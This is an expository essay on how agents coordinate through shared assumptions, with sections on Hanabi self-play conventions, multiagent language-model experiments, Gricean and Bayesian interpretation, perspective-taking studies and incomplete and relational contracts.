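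Each task in the model has two features, the reward from cooperating (r) and the prominence of the agents' common interest (p), each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or compete. If both cooperate, each gains p × r, and if both compete, each loses p × r. If only one competes, that agent takes (1 − p) × (1 − r) from the other. An agent who could see r and p exactly would do best to cooperate whenever r + p was greater than 1, whatever the other did. But the agents only see whether each feature is high or low, meaning above or below some threshold, so they choose the action that gains them the most on average across all tasks that look the same to them.

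Suppose two agents with a threshold of 0.51 face a task with reward r = 0.8 and common interest p = 0.3. They classify it as high in reward and low in common interest. Tasks in this category average r = 0.755 and p = 0.255, so against a partner who cooperates, cooperating has a payoff of 0.755 × 0.255, or about 0.193, while competing has a payoff of 0.245 × 0.745, or about 0.183. Both agents therefore cooperate, and each gains 0.24 from the actual task. Two agents with a threshold of 0.49 would put the task in the same category, but their averages would be 0.745 and 0.245, which reverses the two payoffs, so both would compete and each would lose 0.24.

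Agents with a coarse frame can also do better than agents with perfect perception. If r is 0.8 but p is 0.1, agents who saw the exact numbers would compete and lose 0.08 each. Agents with the 0.51 threshold can't tell this task from the last one, so they cooperate and gain 0.08 each. Across all tasks, the average payoff per agent is about 0.22 with a threshold of 0.51, 0.17 with perfect perception and 0.04 with a threshold of 0.49.

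Gibbons and colleagues imagine a struggling team visiting a successful one. The visitors see their hosts cooperate when the visitors think competing is the only sensible choice. If they ask why, the hosts may say that they saw the same situation and thought a different action was best. Neither team learns from this that it sorts situations into categories. The visitors are already doing the best they can given how they categorize situations, so better incentives or more patience may not be enough to make them copy their hosts.

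Two agents can agree about nearly every description and still act differently about half the time. If one has a threshold of 0.49 and the other 0.51, the model's formula predicts that they will choose different actions on about 48% of tasks. Agents with thresholds of 0.51 and 0.53 are just as far apart but differ on only about 2%, because they treat the ambiguous categories the same way. The sharp change at one half depends on every agent splitting each feature into just two categories, and real categories are messier.

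### Private conventions in Hanabi

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem when they trained programs to cooperate. The usual method is *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing many games with a copy of itself. This works well in chess, where the aim is to beat the opponent, but in a cooperative game the copies can settle on a code that nobody else knows.

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order in each of five colours. Players can give a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than their literal meaning, such as taking a colour hint to also mean "play your newest card".

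In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents separately by the same self-play method, with some differences in network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in *cross-play*, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

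A game with ten levers illustrates Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' remedy. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they win a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are all alike, they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. The other nine are still interchangeable, so two strangers who each choose among those match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. But only one lever is worth 0.9, so both can identify it and score 0.9 every time. Self-play agents never settle on it, because they can agree on one of the better levers during training.

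In Other-Play, the training program randomly relabels, separately for each player, everything that could be swapped without changing the game, which in Hanabi means the colours. If one agent gives a red hint, its partner may see a blue or green one, so a special code for red hints doesn't help. The agent is trained to maximise its average score over all such relabellings, so it learns only conventions that don't depend on particular colours.

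Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, they scored 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game each with an Other-Play agent and a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Some private codes can still work after the relabelling. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so swapping the colours made no difference. The designers must also know in advance which features can be swapped.

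Other-Play is designed to ignore labels, which Schelling's students relied on. That is sensible with an unknown partner, but it wastes any background the two share. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this hurts performance. It compared how several kinds of Hanabi agent played with four kinds of partner. One set of partners came from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 human games. Another was a bot that follows the H-group conventions, a written set of rules that many human players agree to use. Chirra and colleagues gave no points for a game in which the players lost all their lives, while Hu and colleagues let them keep their score, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

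| Hanabi agent | Own copy | Separate run | Human stand-ins | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given H-group rules | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of GPT-6 Astra's program and self-play | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

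Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret a partner's moves as though the partner had played at random until then, which stops private codes from forming. Agents trained separately this way work together almost perfectly but do very badly with a partner who follows human conventions. A Claude agent wrote a program for playing Hanabi and revised it after test games. Giving it the written H-group conventions raised its score with the H-group bot, which follows them, by more than five points but slightly lowered its score with the human stand-ins. A hybrid agent, a neural network that learned by self-play while partly imitating a language model's program, did well with every partner.

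The programs did even better in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one layout where partners must form conventions as they play, separately trained Other-Play agents averaged −11 points together, while programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions averaged 218. Chirra and colleagues note that knowledge the models share from training may help. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six layouts but still beat all the earlier methods, so the models did not simply remember solutions. More likely, they share a more general sense of what moves mean.

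The same research group's cat-and-dog results look much worse. The programs in that study came mostly from older models, which wrote them in one attempt, while the newer agents could test and revise theirs for up to two hours. Newer models alone don't explain the difference, because Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 when it had to choose its moves directly.

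### When agents can stop modelling each other

Shared background can save some of the effort of working out what a partner will do. Drivers in the same country, for example, seldom wonder which side of the road the others will use. In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2024) built a simulation to see whether artificial agents could benefit in the same way.

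Two agents play a card game in which they try to get rid of 98 numbered cards by adding them to rising and falling piles. They can't tell each other what they hold. Each must play at least two cards per turn, but an agent that plays extra cards too eagerly may block its partner's cards, and one that waits too long may find its own blocked. The agents begin with different habits. After each round of 50 games, they adjust their eagerness based on what their partner does and whether the score is improving. Once its partner's behaviour stops changing and its own changes no longer raise the score, an agent assumes that it has common ground and stops adjusting.

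The agents' scores rose to between 87 and 90 cards while they adapted to each other, and stayed there after both had stopped adapting. Agents that played only for their own convenience scored significantly lower. But when an agent wrongly assumed common ground, the pair slowly drifted back towards self-centred play, and could recover only by starting to model the partner again.

The simulation models a limited form of common ground, because its agents have no beliefs about what their partners take for granted and infer agreement from the fact that nothing is changing. Even so, it reproduces both the saving from no longer checking and the danger, since an agent that has stopped checking cannot notice that its partner means something else. In some successful pairs, one agent learned to play more eagerly to suit the other, rather than the two becoming alike.

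### When agents need to differ

Copies of one language model have more background in common than any two people, and often make the same choice without trying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model began work on a computer game at the same moment. Each needed a different name for its branch, its own working copy of the shared code, but 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random would have picked the same name at least 35% of the time, although the number of possible names was practically unlimited. Matching this often would have counted as success in Schelling's experiments, where people tried to make the same choice as each other.

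The same habit did more damage when resources were scarce. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by checking the queue about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Constant checking might have worked for one agent among slower ones, but it failed because all the agents did it. Outside the laboratory, agents will have different histories and come from different companies, so Anthropic expects them to act less alike, but still more alike than people in the same situation.

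Running the same model does not guarantee that agents will coordinate, either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner in the cat-and-dog game was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%. As Alice, it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. The model seems to have relied on a natural code that it did not have. Copies tend to do the same thing in the same position, but Alice and Bob are in different positions, and each has to know how the other will interpret the signal.

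Suppose two copies must each take one of two jobs. If they receive the same instructions and use no randomness, they will choose the same job every time. If each tosses a coin, they will still clash half the time. To do better, they need some difference between them that both recognise. The Oberlin convention for dropped telephone calls relied on such a difference, since both people knew who had placed the call. Similarly, if the agents with the clashing branch names had each added their own serial number, all 30 could have chosen "mvp-game-loop" without clashing.

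## How a listener uses shared assumptions to interpret a message

In the cat-and-dog game, Bob had only a light to interpret. A sentence gives a listener much more information, but the words alone are rarely enough to determine what the speaker means. Suppose Ana and Ben can talk this time. On Friday she asks, "Are we still on for tomorrow?", and he answers, "The café's shut for repairs." He hasn't said yes or no, but she understands at once that he will meet her at the bakery.

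### From what is said to what is meant

Paul Grice explained how listeners do this in the same 1967 lectures that gave common ground its name. They presume that the speaker is cooperating. For Grice this meant saying what the conversation needs at that point: enough but not too much, true as far as the speaker knows, relevant and clear. Ana can then reason as follows:

1. Taken literally, Ben's remark about the café doesn't answer her question.
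2. She has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating, so he must think it does answer it.
3. It would if he were relying on what they have done before when the café was shut, which was to go to the bakery.
4. He knows that she remembers this too, and that she can work out that he is relying on it.
5. So he means that they are still on, at the bakery.

A friend joining them for the first time could reason just as well and still conclude that Saturday was off, because the third step depends on a memory that only Ana and Ben have.

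A listener can misunderstand a message by failing to use knowledge he shares with the speaker. In *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, Keysar (2008) gives an example from early in his marriage. He and his wife were in a Jerusalem bookshop before Passover when she pointed to a table of books for the Seder, the festive meal, and said, "So, the Seder is going to be all in Hebrew?" He took this only as a request for information, answered "Of course" and went on browsing. She had meant that they should buy a copy in English. Because they both knew that she didn't know Hebrew, she thought her meaning was obvious and his answer rude, and she didn't talk to him for a couple of days.

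Even a plain statement adds to the common ground only if the speaker and listener share certain assumptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Wilma tells Betty that Fred snores. For his snoring to become common ground, both must already assume that Wilma is sincere and that Betty trusts her to be right. A listener may also understand a hint without its meaning becoming common ground. If a driver stopped for speeding asks whether there is any way to settle the matter right now, the officer can tell that the driver is offering a bribe, but neither of them has to acknowledge it.

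### Three sources of common ground

In 1981, Clark and Marshall named three main sources of the shared basis that people rely on for common ground.

One source of shared assumptions is the surroundings that both people can see. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a friend called Jill who sits down across the desk from you and asks to see "this book". The shelves are full of books, but only one, about yellow slugs, lies on the desk between you, so she must mean that one. This inference assumes that you are both paying attention to the same scene and that each of you can see that the other is.

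The second source is earlier conversation. Once Ben has mentioned a cousin who plays the cello, Ana can ask how "she" is getting on, provided that Ana understood him and both remember the conversation. The third source is membership of a community, such as the two ophthalmologists' profession. Each person assumes that the other belongs to the community and that everyone in it knows the thing in question. Either assumption can be wrong even if nothing in the conversation shows it.

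### Interpretation as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows how these assumptions combine with the words. Let u be the speaker's words and m a possible meaning. The probability that the listener should give to m after hearing u is

P(m | u) = P(u | m) × P(m) / Σ P(u | m′) × P(m′)

where the sum runs over all the meanings m′ that the listener considers. P(m) is the probability the listener gave to m before hearing the words, based on the situation and on what the two people share. P(u | m) is the probability that a speaker who meant m would have chosen those words. Background assumptions affect both.

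Suppose that on Monday Ana writes to Ben, "Can you collect the cake next Friday?" She means this week's Friday, but the words fit the following week's Friday equally well, so they don't change the probabilities Ben assigned to the two dates beforehand. Ana assumes he gave this week's Friday a probability of 0.9. In fact, he thinks the party is the following week and gave that week's Friday a probability of 0.7. Collecting the cake on the wrong day would lower their payoff by 20, and a clarifying message would lower it by 3.

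Ben estimates a 0.3 chance of being wrong if he acts on the likelier meaning. His expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is more than 3, so he should ask. Ana is thinking of a different listener, who favours her meaning and sees only a 0.1 chance of being wrong. That listener's expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than 3, so Ana sees no need to say more.

Ben's question saves the cake, because Ana meant this Friday and he would otherwise have come a week late, losing them the full 20. If he had been surer of the later date, giving it a probability of 0.9 and this Friday 0.1, his own expected loss from guessing would also have been 2. He would not have asked and Ana would not have elaborated, so they would certainly have misunderstood each other even though each had calculated correctly from their own assumptions.

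The wording did nothing to help Ben in this example. The *rational speech act model*, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes how a listener can get more from words than their literal meaning. Suppose a table holds a blue cup, a blue plate and a green cup, each equally likely to be what Ana wants, and she can say only one word. She says "blue". The model works in three steps:

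1. A purely literal listener who heard "blue" would choose the blue cup or the blue plate with probability 1/2 each. On hearing "plate", this listener would always choose the plate.
2. A speaker picks among the true words in proportion to how well each would work on the literal listener. If she wants the plate, "plate" works every time and "blue" half the time, so she says "blue" with probability 1/3. If she wants the blue cup, "blue" and "cup" each work half the time, so she says "blue" with probability 1/2.
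3. The real listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. The probability that she wants the cup is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

Ben therefore leans towards the blue cup, because if Ana had wanted the plate she would probably have said "plate". This calculation expresses Grice's reasoning in numbers. Ben's inference also depends on what he thinks Ana can see. If a screen hides the green cup from her, "cup" would identify the blue cup for her as surely as "plate" identifies the plate. She would then say "blue" with probability 1/3 whichever of the two she wanted, and Ben could only guess.

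### When the two sides assume different things

In the rational speech act model, the speaker and listener start from the same assumptions. In *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* (NeurIPS 2023), Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto object that such models assume away the main difficulty. They prove that when two agents share everything, the speaker and listener face the same problem, as if a single agent were talking to itself.

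In their own theory, each agent has a *communication plan*, a table that assigns a probability to each pair of message and meaning. The common ground is the range of plans open to each agent, given what it knows about the other. The narrower these ranges, the stronger the common ground. In the earlier models, the ranges were so narrow that both agents had to follow the same plan. When the common ground is weakest, each agent knows only what the other expected before the exchange: which meanings the speaker is likely to want to convey, and which messages the listener is likely to expect. If the two ranges have no plan in common, the agents can agree only approximately.

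The agents look for the pair of plans that minimizes a total of three terms. The first measures how far the two plans differ, and the second measures how far the speaker's choice of messages departs from what the listener expects. The third depends on how closely the speaker's messages are tied to her meanings, and its weight can be positive, zero or negative. When the weight is positive, close ties raise the total, and agents at the weak end do best with a useless plan in which the speaker chooses messages in the same way whatever she means. When it is zero, any plan they agree on is as good as any other. When it is negative, they gain by using everything they know about each other. So agreement alone doesn't make communication informative. Hao and colleagues don't explain how agents come to have any particular common ground, which they treat as a separate problem that has to be solved first.

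An earlier theory, *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), proves that the best plans change smoothly as the agents' assumptions change, so a slight mismatch alters the probabilities only slightly. But a listener often has to act on one meaning, so even a slight change in probability can change what he does. If Ben's probability for this week fell from 0.51 to 0.49, he would collect the cake a week later. The theory also gives agents a quick way to correct their plans, but they first have to notice that their assumptions differ, and people do this mostly by talking.

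### Grounding

*Grounding* is the exchange by which speaker and listener establish that the listener has understood a message well enough for their purpose. Clark and Susan Brennan described it in 1991. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) summarises it as one person presenting something and the other accepting it. Ben might accept Ana's message by writing "will do" or asking when the shop closes. Or he might start a repair by asking whether she means the 9th or the 16th. People settle on names for things in the same way. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes work by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs in which one person proposes a way of referring to something, and the other accepts, refines or repairs it.

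Because people need to understand each other only "well enough for their purpose", they can avoid the generals' endless confirmations. In the cake example, clarifying is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 3/20, or 0.15. If it were a wedding cake and the loss from a mistake were 200, the threshold would fall to 0.015, and Ana would do well to give the date without waiting for a question. The time and effort needed to clarify matter just as much, and they depend on the medium. Across a table, Ben can raise an eyebrow and Ana will add "this week", while a question sent by post may take days to answer. Clark also held that people try to limit their combined effort, not only their own. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) calls this the principle of least collaborative effort. Writing "the 9th" takes Ana almost no effort and would save two further messages.

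This can fail because an acceptance also has to be interpreted. Ben would write "will do" whichever Friday he had in mind, so his reply should not change Ana's estimate. "I'll fetch it on the 9th, after work" would settle it, because he would write that only if he had understood her. People often treat the first kind of reply as if it were the second. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* points out that apparent acceptance can hide a misunderstanding, and that people readily take silence for agreement. Pairs of AI agents also fail to establish that they have understood each other.

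### Listeners who ignore what the speaker can see

In the second half of Keysar and colleagues' story about Jill, there is also a book about spiders on the desk, which Jill can't see because a computer monitor is in the way. A listener who used only common ground would never consider the spider book when Jill says "this book".

To find out whether listeners consider objects that the speaker can't see, Keysar and colleagues seated a listener and a director on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots. The director, who was in fact an assistant following a script, told the listener how to rearrange the objects in the grid. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the listener could see what they held. In one arrangement, the listener saw three candles and the director saw only the larger two. When the director said "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the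 two he could see.

On average, the 20 listeners looked at the hidden object more than half a second before they looked at the right one. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the trials and moved it in 17%. When the hidden slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. Keysar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 40 new listeners, who put the hidden objects in place themselves and so almost certainly knew that the director couldn't see them. These listeners still reached for the hidden object in 20% of the trials.

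Keysar concluded that listeners begin with their own view of the scene and use what they know about the speaker's view to correct mistakes. A comparison with children supports this. Adults looked at the hidden object as quickly as children did, but after looking at it they reached for it 21% of the time, compared with 51% for children. The correction also seems to take effort, since adults made more of these errors when they had to remember five sets of numbers than when they had to remember two.

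People may make less effort to consider a speaker's perspective when they know the speaker well. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) reports that listeners mistakenly moved an object hidden from the speaker in 24% of trials when a friend was directing them and in 15% when a stranger was. They were about equally likely to look at the object in both cases, but slower to correct themselves with a friend. Listeners may check less with a friend because they assume the friend sees things the same way.

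Culture may matter as well. Keysar's chapter describes an experiment in which most native English speakers were confused at least once by a hidden block, while native Mandarin speakers at the same university almost never were. He attributes this to a habit of attending to other people that is stronger in East Asian cultures. However, the two groups of students may also have differed in many ways besides language and upbringing.

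### Speakers and listeners who overrate their success

Speakers could make up for their listeners' mistakes if they knew when they had been unclear. Keysar and Anne Henly tested whether speakers know this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). In each of 40 pairs, one person read out ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun" and tried to convey one of the two meanings by tone of voice. According to the Chicago Maroon, speakers believed their listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. People who heard recordings and knew the intended meaning estimated 56%, so knowing the meaning does not explain the speakers' optimism. Keysar and Henly suggested that speakers are misled by the effort they put in and by knowing which words they stressed.

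Long acquaintance did not help listeners much in interpreting ambiguous phrases. Savitsky and colleagues had 24 married couples, together for 14 years on average, sit facing away from each other and say phrases that each had four possible meanings. Speakers rated their confidence that they had been understood at 6.3 on a ten-point scale for spouses and 5.0 for strangers, but spouses did no better than strangers. In a similar test with students, friends did slightly better than strangers, but by much less than the speakers expected.

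Listeners misjudge themselves even more. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) recorded speakers saying sentences such as "What time is it?" with one of four intentions, for example impatience to leave or plain curiosity. Listeners saw a translation when the recording was not in their own language, so they always knew what the words meant. They had to pick the intention, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

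| Listeners' native language | Language of the recording | Actually right | Believed they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% |

The closer the recording was to the listeners' own language, the more they overrated their understanding. If Ben were this overconfident in the cake example, he would expect to be right 89% of the time, calculate an expected loss of 0.11 × 20 = 2.2, and not ask. If he were actually wrong 58% of the time, his loss would average 0.58 × 20 = 11.6.

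Speakers and listeners can both overestimate how well a message was understood. The Language Log post *Illusions of understanding* describes an experiment with Chinese speakers in which listeners identified the intended meaning 44% of the time. The speakers thought the figure was 70%, and the listeners thought it was 85%. Parties to contracts are similarly overconfident about the terms they sign.

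These experiments took away most of what people normally rely on. Someone who hears a recording of a stranger asking the time has no shared surroundings or earlier conversation to draw on, so the low scores are little evidence of how often people misunderstand each other in everyday conversation. The high confidence is more informative, since people who rely on context should be less sure when they have none. Ren and colleagues also point to a 2010 study of hospital shift changes, in which departing doctors failed to pass on much of the important information about their patients without realising it, even though the doctors shared surroundings and a profession and could ask questions.

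### How early listeners use common ground

Other researchers have found that listeners take the speaker's perspective into account from the start. In 2008, Daphna Heller, Daniel Grodner and Michael Tanenhaus tracked listeners' eyes as they followed instructions such as "Pick up the big duck". The display held a big and a small duck, and a big and a small box. After hearing only "the big", a listener cannot tell whether the speaker will name the duck or the box. But if the small box is hidden from the speaker, she sees only one box and has no reason to call it big. Listeners settled on the duck sooner when the small box was hidden. Before the phrase was complete, they had already used what the speaker could see and Grice's assumption that speakers do not add needless words.

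*Evidence against egocentric prediction during language comprehension* tested whether listeners predict from their own perspective when they can't tell what a speaker will say next. Listeners heard sentences that began "They would like to wear" while looking at pictures that included a tie and a dress. They quickly looked at the wearable items, but men did not favour the tie and women did not favour the dress.

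*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* offers another explanation for Keysar's own results, arguing that the scripted instructions were uncooperative because they gave less information than real speakers give in that situation. A director who knows that some slots are hidden from her can guess that they may hold a similar object, so she will tend to say "the cassette tape" rather than "the tape". A listener who expects this has some reason to think that "the tape" means the roll of sticky tape in the hidden slot. When directors chose their own words, listeners made fewer errors. On this view, the listeners were reasoning about the speaker but expected her to be more helpful than she was.

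Keysar can reply that the hidden object caused trouble even when it fit the words no better than the visible one. When the hidden truck was the same size as the visible one, adults were just as likely to go wrong, often by asking "Which truck?". But it is odd to count that question as a failure, since it takes a second or two and prevents a mistake, which is how grounding is supposed to work.

Much of the evidence fits a middle position, in which the listener weighs the speaker's perspective against other evidence from the start. Suppose a listener thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the director means the hidden candle, but that the words "the small candle" are nine times as likely to be used for that candle as for the visible one. By Bayes' rule, the two candles are then equally probable, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. This listener uses common ground from the start but will still look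 at the wrong candle, and may sometimes reach for it.

How much weight listeners give to the speaker's perspective also depends on their instructions. In *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) began the task with a worked example that showed the whole inference from what the speaker could see to what the speaker must mean. Listeners then did much better, though some errors remained. Most of them could evidently make the inference but had needed a prompt.

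## How contracts rely on what the parties leave unsaid

A contract has to settle questions that may come up years after the parties wrote it, sometimes before a judge who knows neither of them. The parties can spell out much more than Ana did about the cake, but not everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. But the buyer surely doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and the seller probably doesn't intend to promise peas if a hurricane destroys the crop.

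### Why no contract covers everything

Economists use the term *complete contingent contract* for an enforceable agreement that fixes what each side owes in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short partly because nobody can think of every situation, and partly because covering those they can think of may not be worth the trouble. A clause that costs $500 in lawyers' time and covers a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 saves only $10 on average.

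Other terms are useless because no court could apply them. An employer may see that someone works carelessly but be unable to prove it, or even to define carelessness unambiguously. Parties also leave some gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or prefer to let a judge decide later with better information. A seller who knows of a risk may keep quiet about it because asking for a clause would alert the buyer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that incomplete contracts are normal and that careful drafting would not make them complete.

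### How courts fill the gaps

In the United States, judges fill many of these gaps under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted with variations. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* gives New York's version. A *course of performance* is how the parties have acted under the present contract, when it calls for repeated acts and one side has knowingly accepted the other's performance. A *course of dealing* is how they acted under earlier contracts with each other. A *usage of trade* is a practice so regular in a place or line of business that people there can expect others to observe it.

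Suppose a café orders "ten dozen rolls" a week from a bakery. If bakers in the area count thirteen to the dozen, the café can expect 130 rolls. But if the bakery always sent 120 under last year's contract and the café accepted them, that course of dealing outranks the custom of the trade. If the bakery has sent 130 every week under this year's contract, that practice outranks last year's. And if the new contract specifies "120 rolls", the bakery owes 120, because express terms outrank all three. Judges use this ranking only when they can't reasonably read all the evidence as consistent.

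So what these two parties have done counts for more than what people in their trade usually do. Clark and Marshall counted both earlier exchanges and membership of a community as sources of common ground. The law goes beyond common ground in one respect, because a usage can bind a party who *should* have known about it. A new bakery might therefore owe the café 130 rolls without ever having heard of a baker's dozen.

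This background can change a contract a great deal. The paving company Nanakuli bought asphalt from Shell in Hawaii under a contract that set the price at whatever Shell posted at the time of delivery. Nanakuli argued that suppliers there gave "price protection", charging the old price for work a paver had already bid on. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarises cases for law students, Shell had raised its price only twice before under the contract and had given price protection both times. The court held that a jury could find a course of performance in those two instances, and that price protection was a prevalent usage of the trade. Nanakuli could therefore rely on a term that was not in the written contract.

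Formalist scholars such as Lisa Bernstein, Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott want judges to keep closer to the written words of a contract. A judge sees the trade from outside and learns its customs from witnesses the two sides picked. The judge may also mistake a favour for an obligation. Firms often go easy on a customer they want to keep, but may want the strict terms to apply once the relationship has broken down. If courts turn these favours into duties, firms have a reason to grant fewer.

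### What business people do instead

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, mostly from manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin, and found this kind of ambiguous custom. A buyer who cancelled an order for 1,000 widgets legally owed the seller's expenses and lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales people said they often had to accept this.

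It is unclear whether free cancellation is a usage of trade. It is regular enough for buyers to count on it, but sellers may have put up with it only to keep their customers. One lawyer also told Macaulay that the right to back out had "very vague limits". A court that enforced this custom would have to invent the limits, and the formalists worry about courts doing that.

Macaulay's other findings make their alternative look less attractive. Judges can stick to the written terms only if the parties agreed on some, and often they hadn't. A buyer would send an order with its own conditions in small print on the back, the seller would reply with a form containing different ones, and usually nobody read either. A packaging manufacturer checked its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that 59.5% to 75% of them involved no agreement on these conditions or no binding contract at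 all.

Defenders of the Code can also point to its safeguards. A party that relies on a usage must prove it as a fact and give the other side fair notice, and firms that dislike a custom can exclude it, as the café and the bakery did by writing "120 rolls". Formalists can reply that firms that like a custom could just as easily write it in. The question is then which default causes fewer mistakes and saves more drafting, and the answer probably differs by trade. A court could easily be wrong about a custom on cancellation, though it is unlikely to be wrong about a baker's dozen.

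Most of the people Macaulay interviewed avoided the courts, and none of the 12 purchasing agents or 10 sales managers had been in a contract case that went through trial. Even when a detailed contract covered a problem, they often negotiated as if there were no contract. One purchasing agent said that you phone the other man, and that you don't read contract clauses at each other if you want to do business again. The engineers who wrote and read specifications knew the customs of both industries, so they rarely misunderstood what the seller had to make. Sales people and purchasing agents had sometimes known each other for 25 years, and a supplier that let a customer down could expect other customers to hear of it.

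Written contracts still mattered to the manufacturers Macaulay studied. They planned unusual or risky deals in detail, and a strong legal position could help in a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it. Macaulay called the study preliminary, and these firms, all in one state in the early 1960s, may have relied on personal ties more than most firms do now.

### Promises that no court enforces

Economists use the term *relational contract* for an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, explain the idea with a game. A supplier decides whether to trust a buyer. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he keeps his promise, each gets 1. If he breaks it, he gets 2 and she loses 1. In a single deal, he would do best to break his promise, so she shouldn't trust him.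 But if they deal repeatedly, she can trust him until he breaks a promise and then stop trusting him for good.

Let C be what the buyer gets in each period while he cooperates, D what he gets in the period when he breaks his promise, and P what he gets in each period afterwards. Let r be the interest rate at which he discounts the future, which is higher if the relationship is likely to end soon. One dollar in every future period is then worth 1/r dollars today. He does better by keeping his promise if

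(C − P) / r > D − C

The left side is the value of future dealings, and the right side is the gain from breaking the promise. Solving for r gives r < (C − P)/(D − C). With the payoffs above, the buyer keeps his promise if r is below 1. If one day he could get 12 by breaking it, the limit would fall to 1/11, or about 0.09, and a buyer with an r of 0.1 would break it.

The studies that Gibbons and Henderson cite broadly fit this condition. People in experiments cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. Vietnamese firms in the 1990s gave more credit to buyers who had few similar suppliers nearby and so had more to lose by not paying. Governments took over foreign oil companies' assets more often when oil prices were high.

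Better formal contracts can make informal ones harder to keep. *Deals That Start When You Sign Them* (Gibbons, 2021) describes a model of a firm that pays a formal piece rate for work it can measure and promises a bonus for contributions it can't. If the piece rate works nearly as well by itself, the firm loses little by cheating on the bonus, since it can hire someone else on the piece rate alone. In the formula, P is then close to C. With C = 1, D = 2 and P = 0.95, the promise holds only if r is below 0.05.

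### Credibility and clarity

This calculation assumes that both parties know what would count as keeping the promise. One of the lawyers Macaulay interviewed was sick of clients who said "We can trust old Max", when the difficulty was reaching an agreement that both sides understood. Gibbons and Henderson likewise distinguish the *credibility problem*, whether to believe that someone will keep a promise, from the *clarity problem*, whether both sides share an understanding of what the promise requires.

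Lincoln Electric, which makes arc welders, had solved the credibility problem at its Cleveland plant. For decades it had paid workers a discretionary bonus that on average roughly matched their piece-rate pay, and both sides thought the bonuses fair. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much money that it made an overall loss, despite record earnings in Cleveland. While all the operations were in Cleveland, nobody had needed to ask whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Management based the bonuses on Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay them.

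A similar misunderstanding arose at the investment bank CS First Boston after the Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control. For two years the whole industry did poorly, and the bankers' bonuses were low but comparable to those at other banks. In the third year the bank improved but did worse than its competitors, and Credit Suisse raised bonuses, but not to the level that other banks paid. The American bankers thought the policy had always been to match the market, while the Swiss thought it had always been to pay for performance. The disagreement ended with many prominent bankers leaving.

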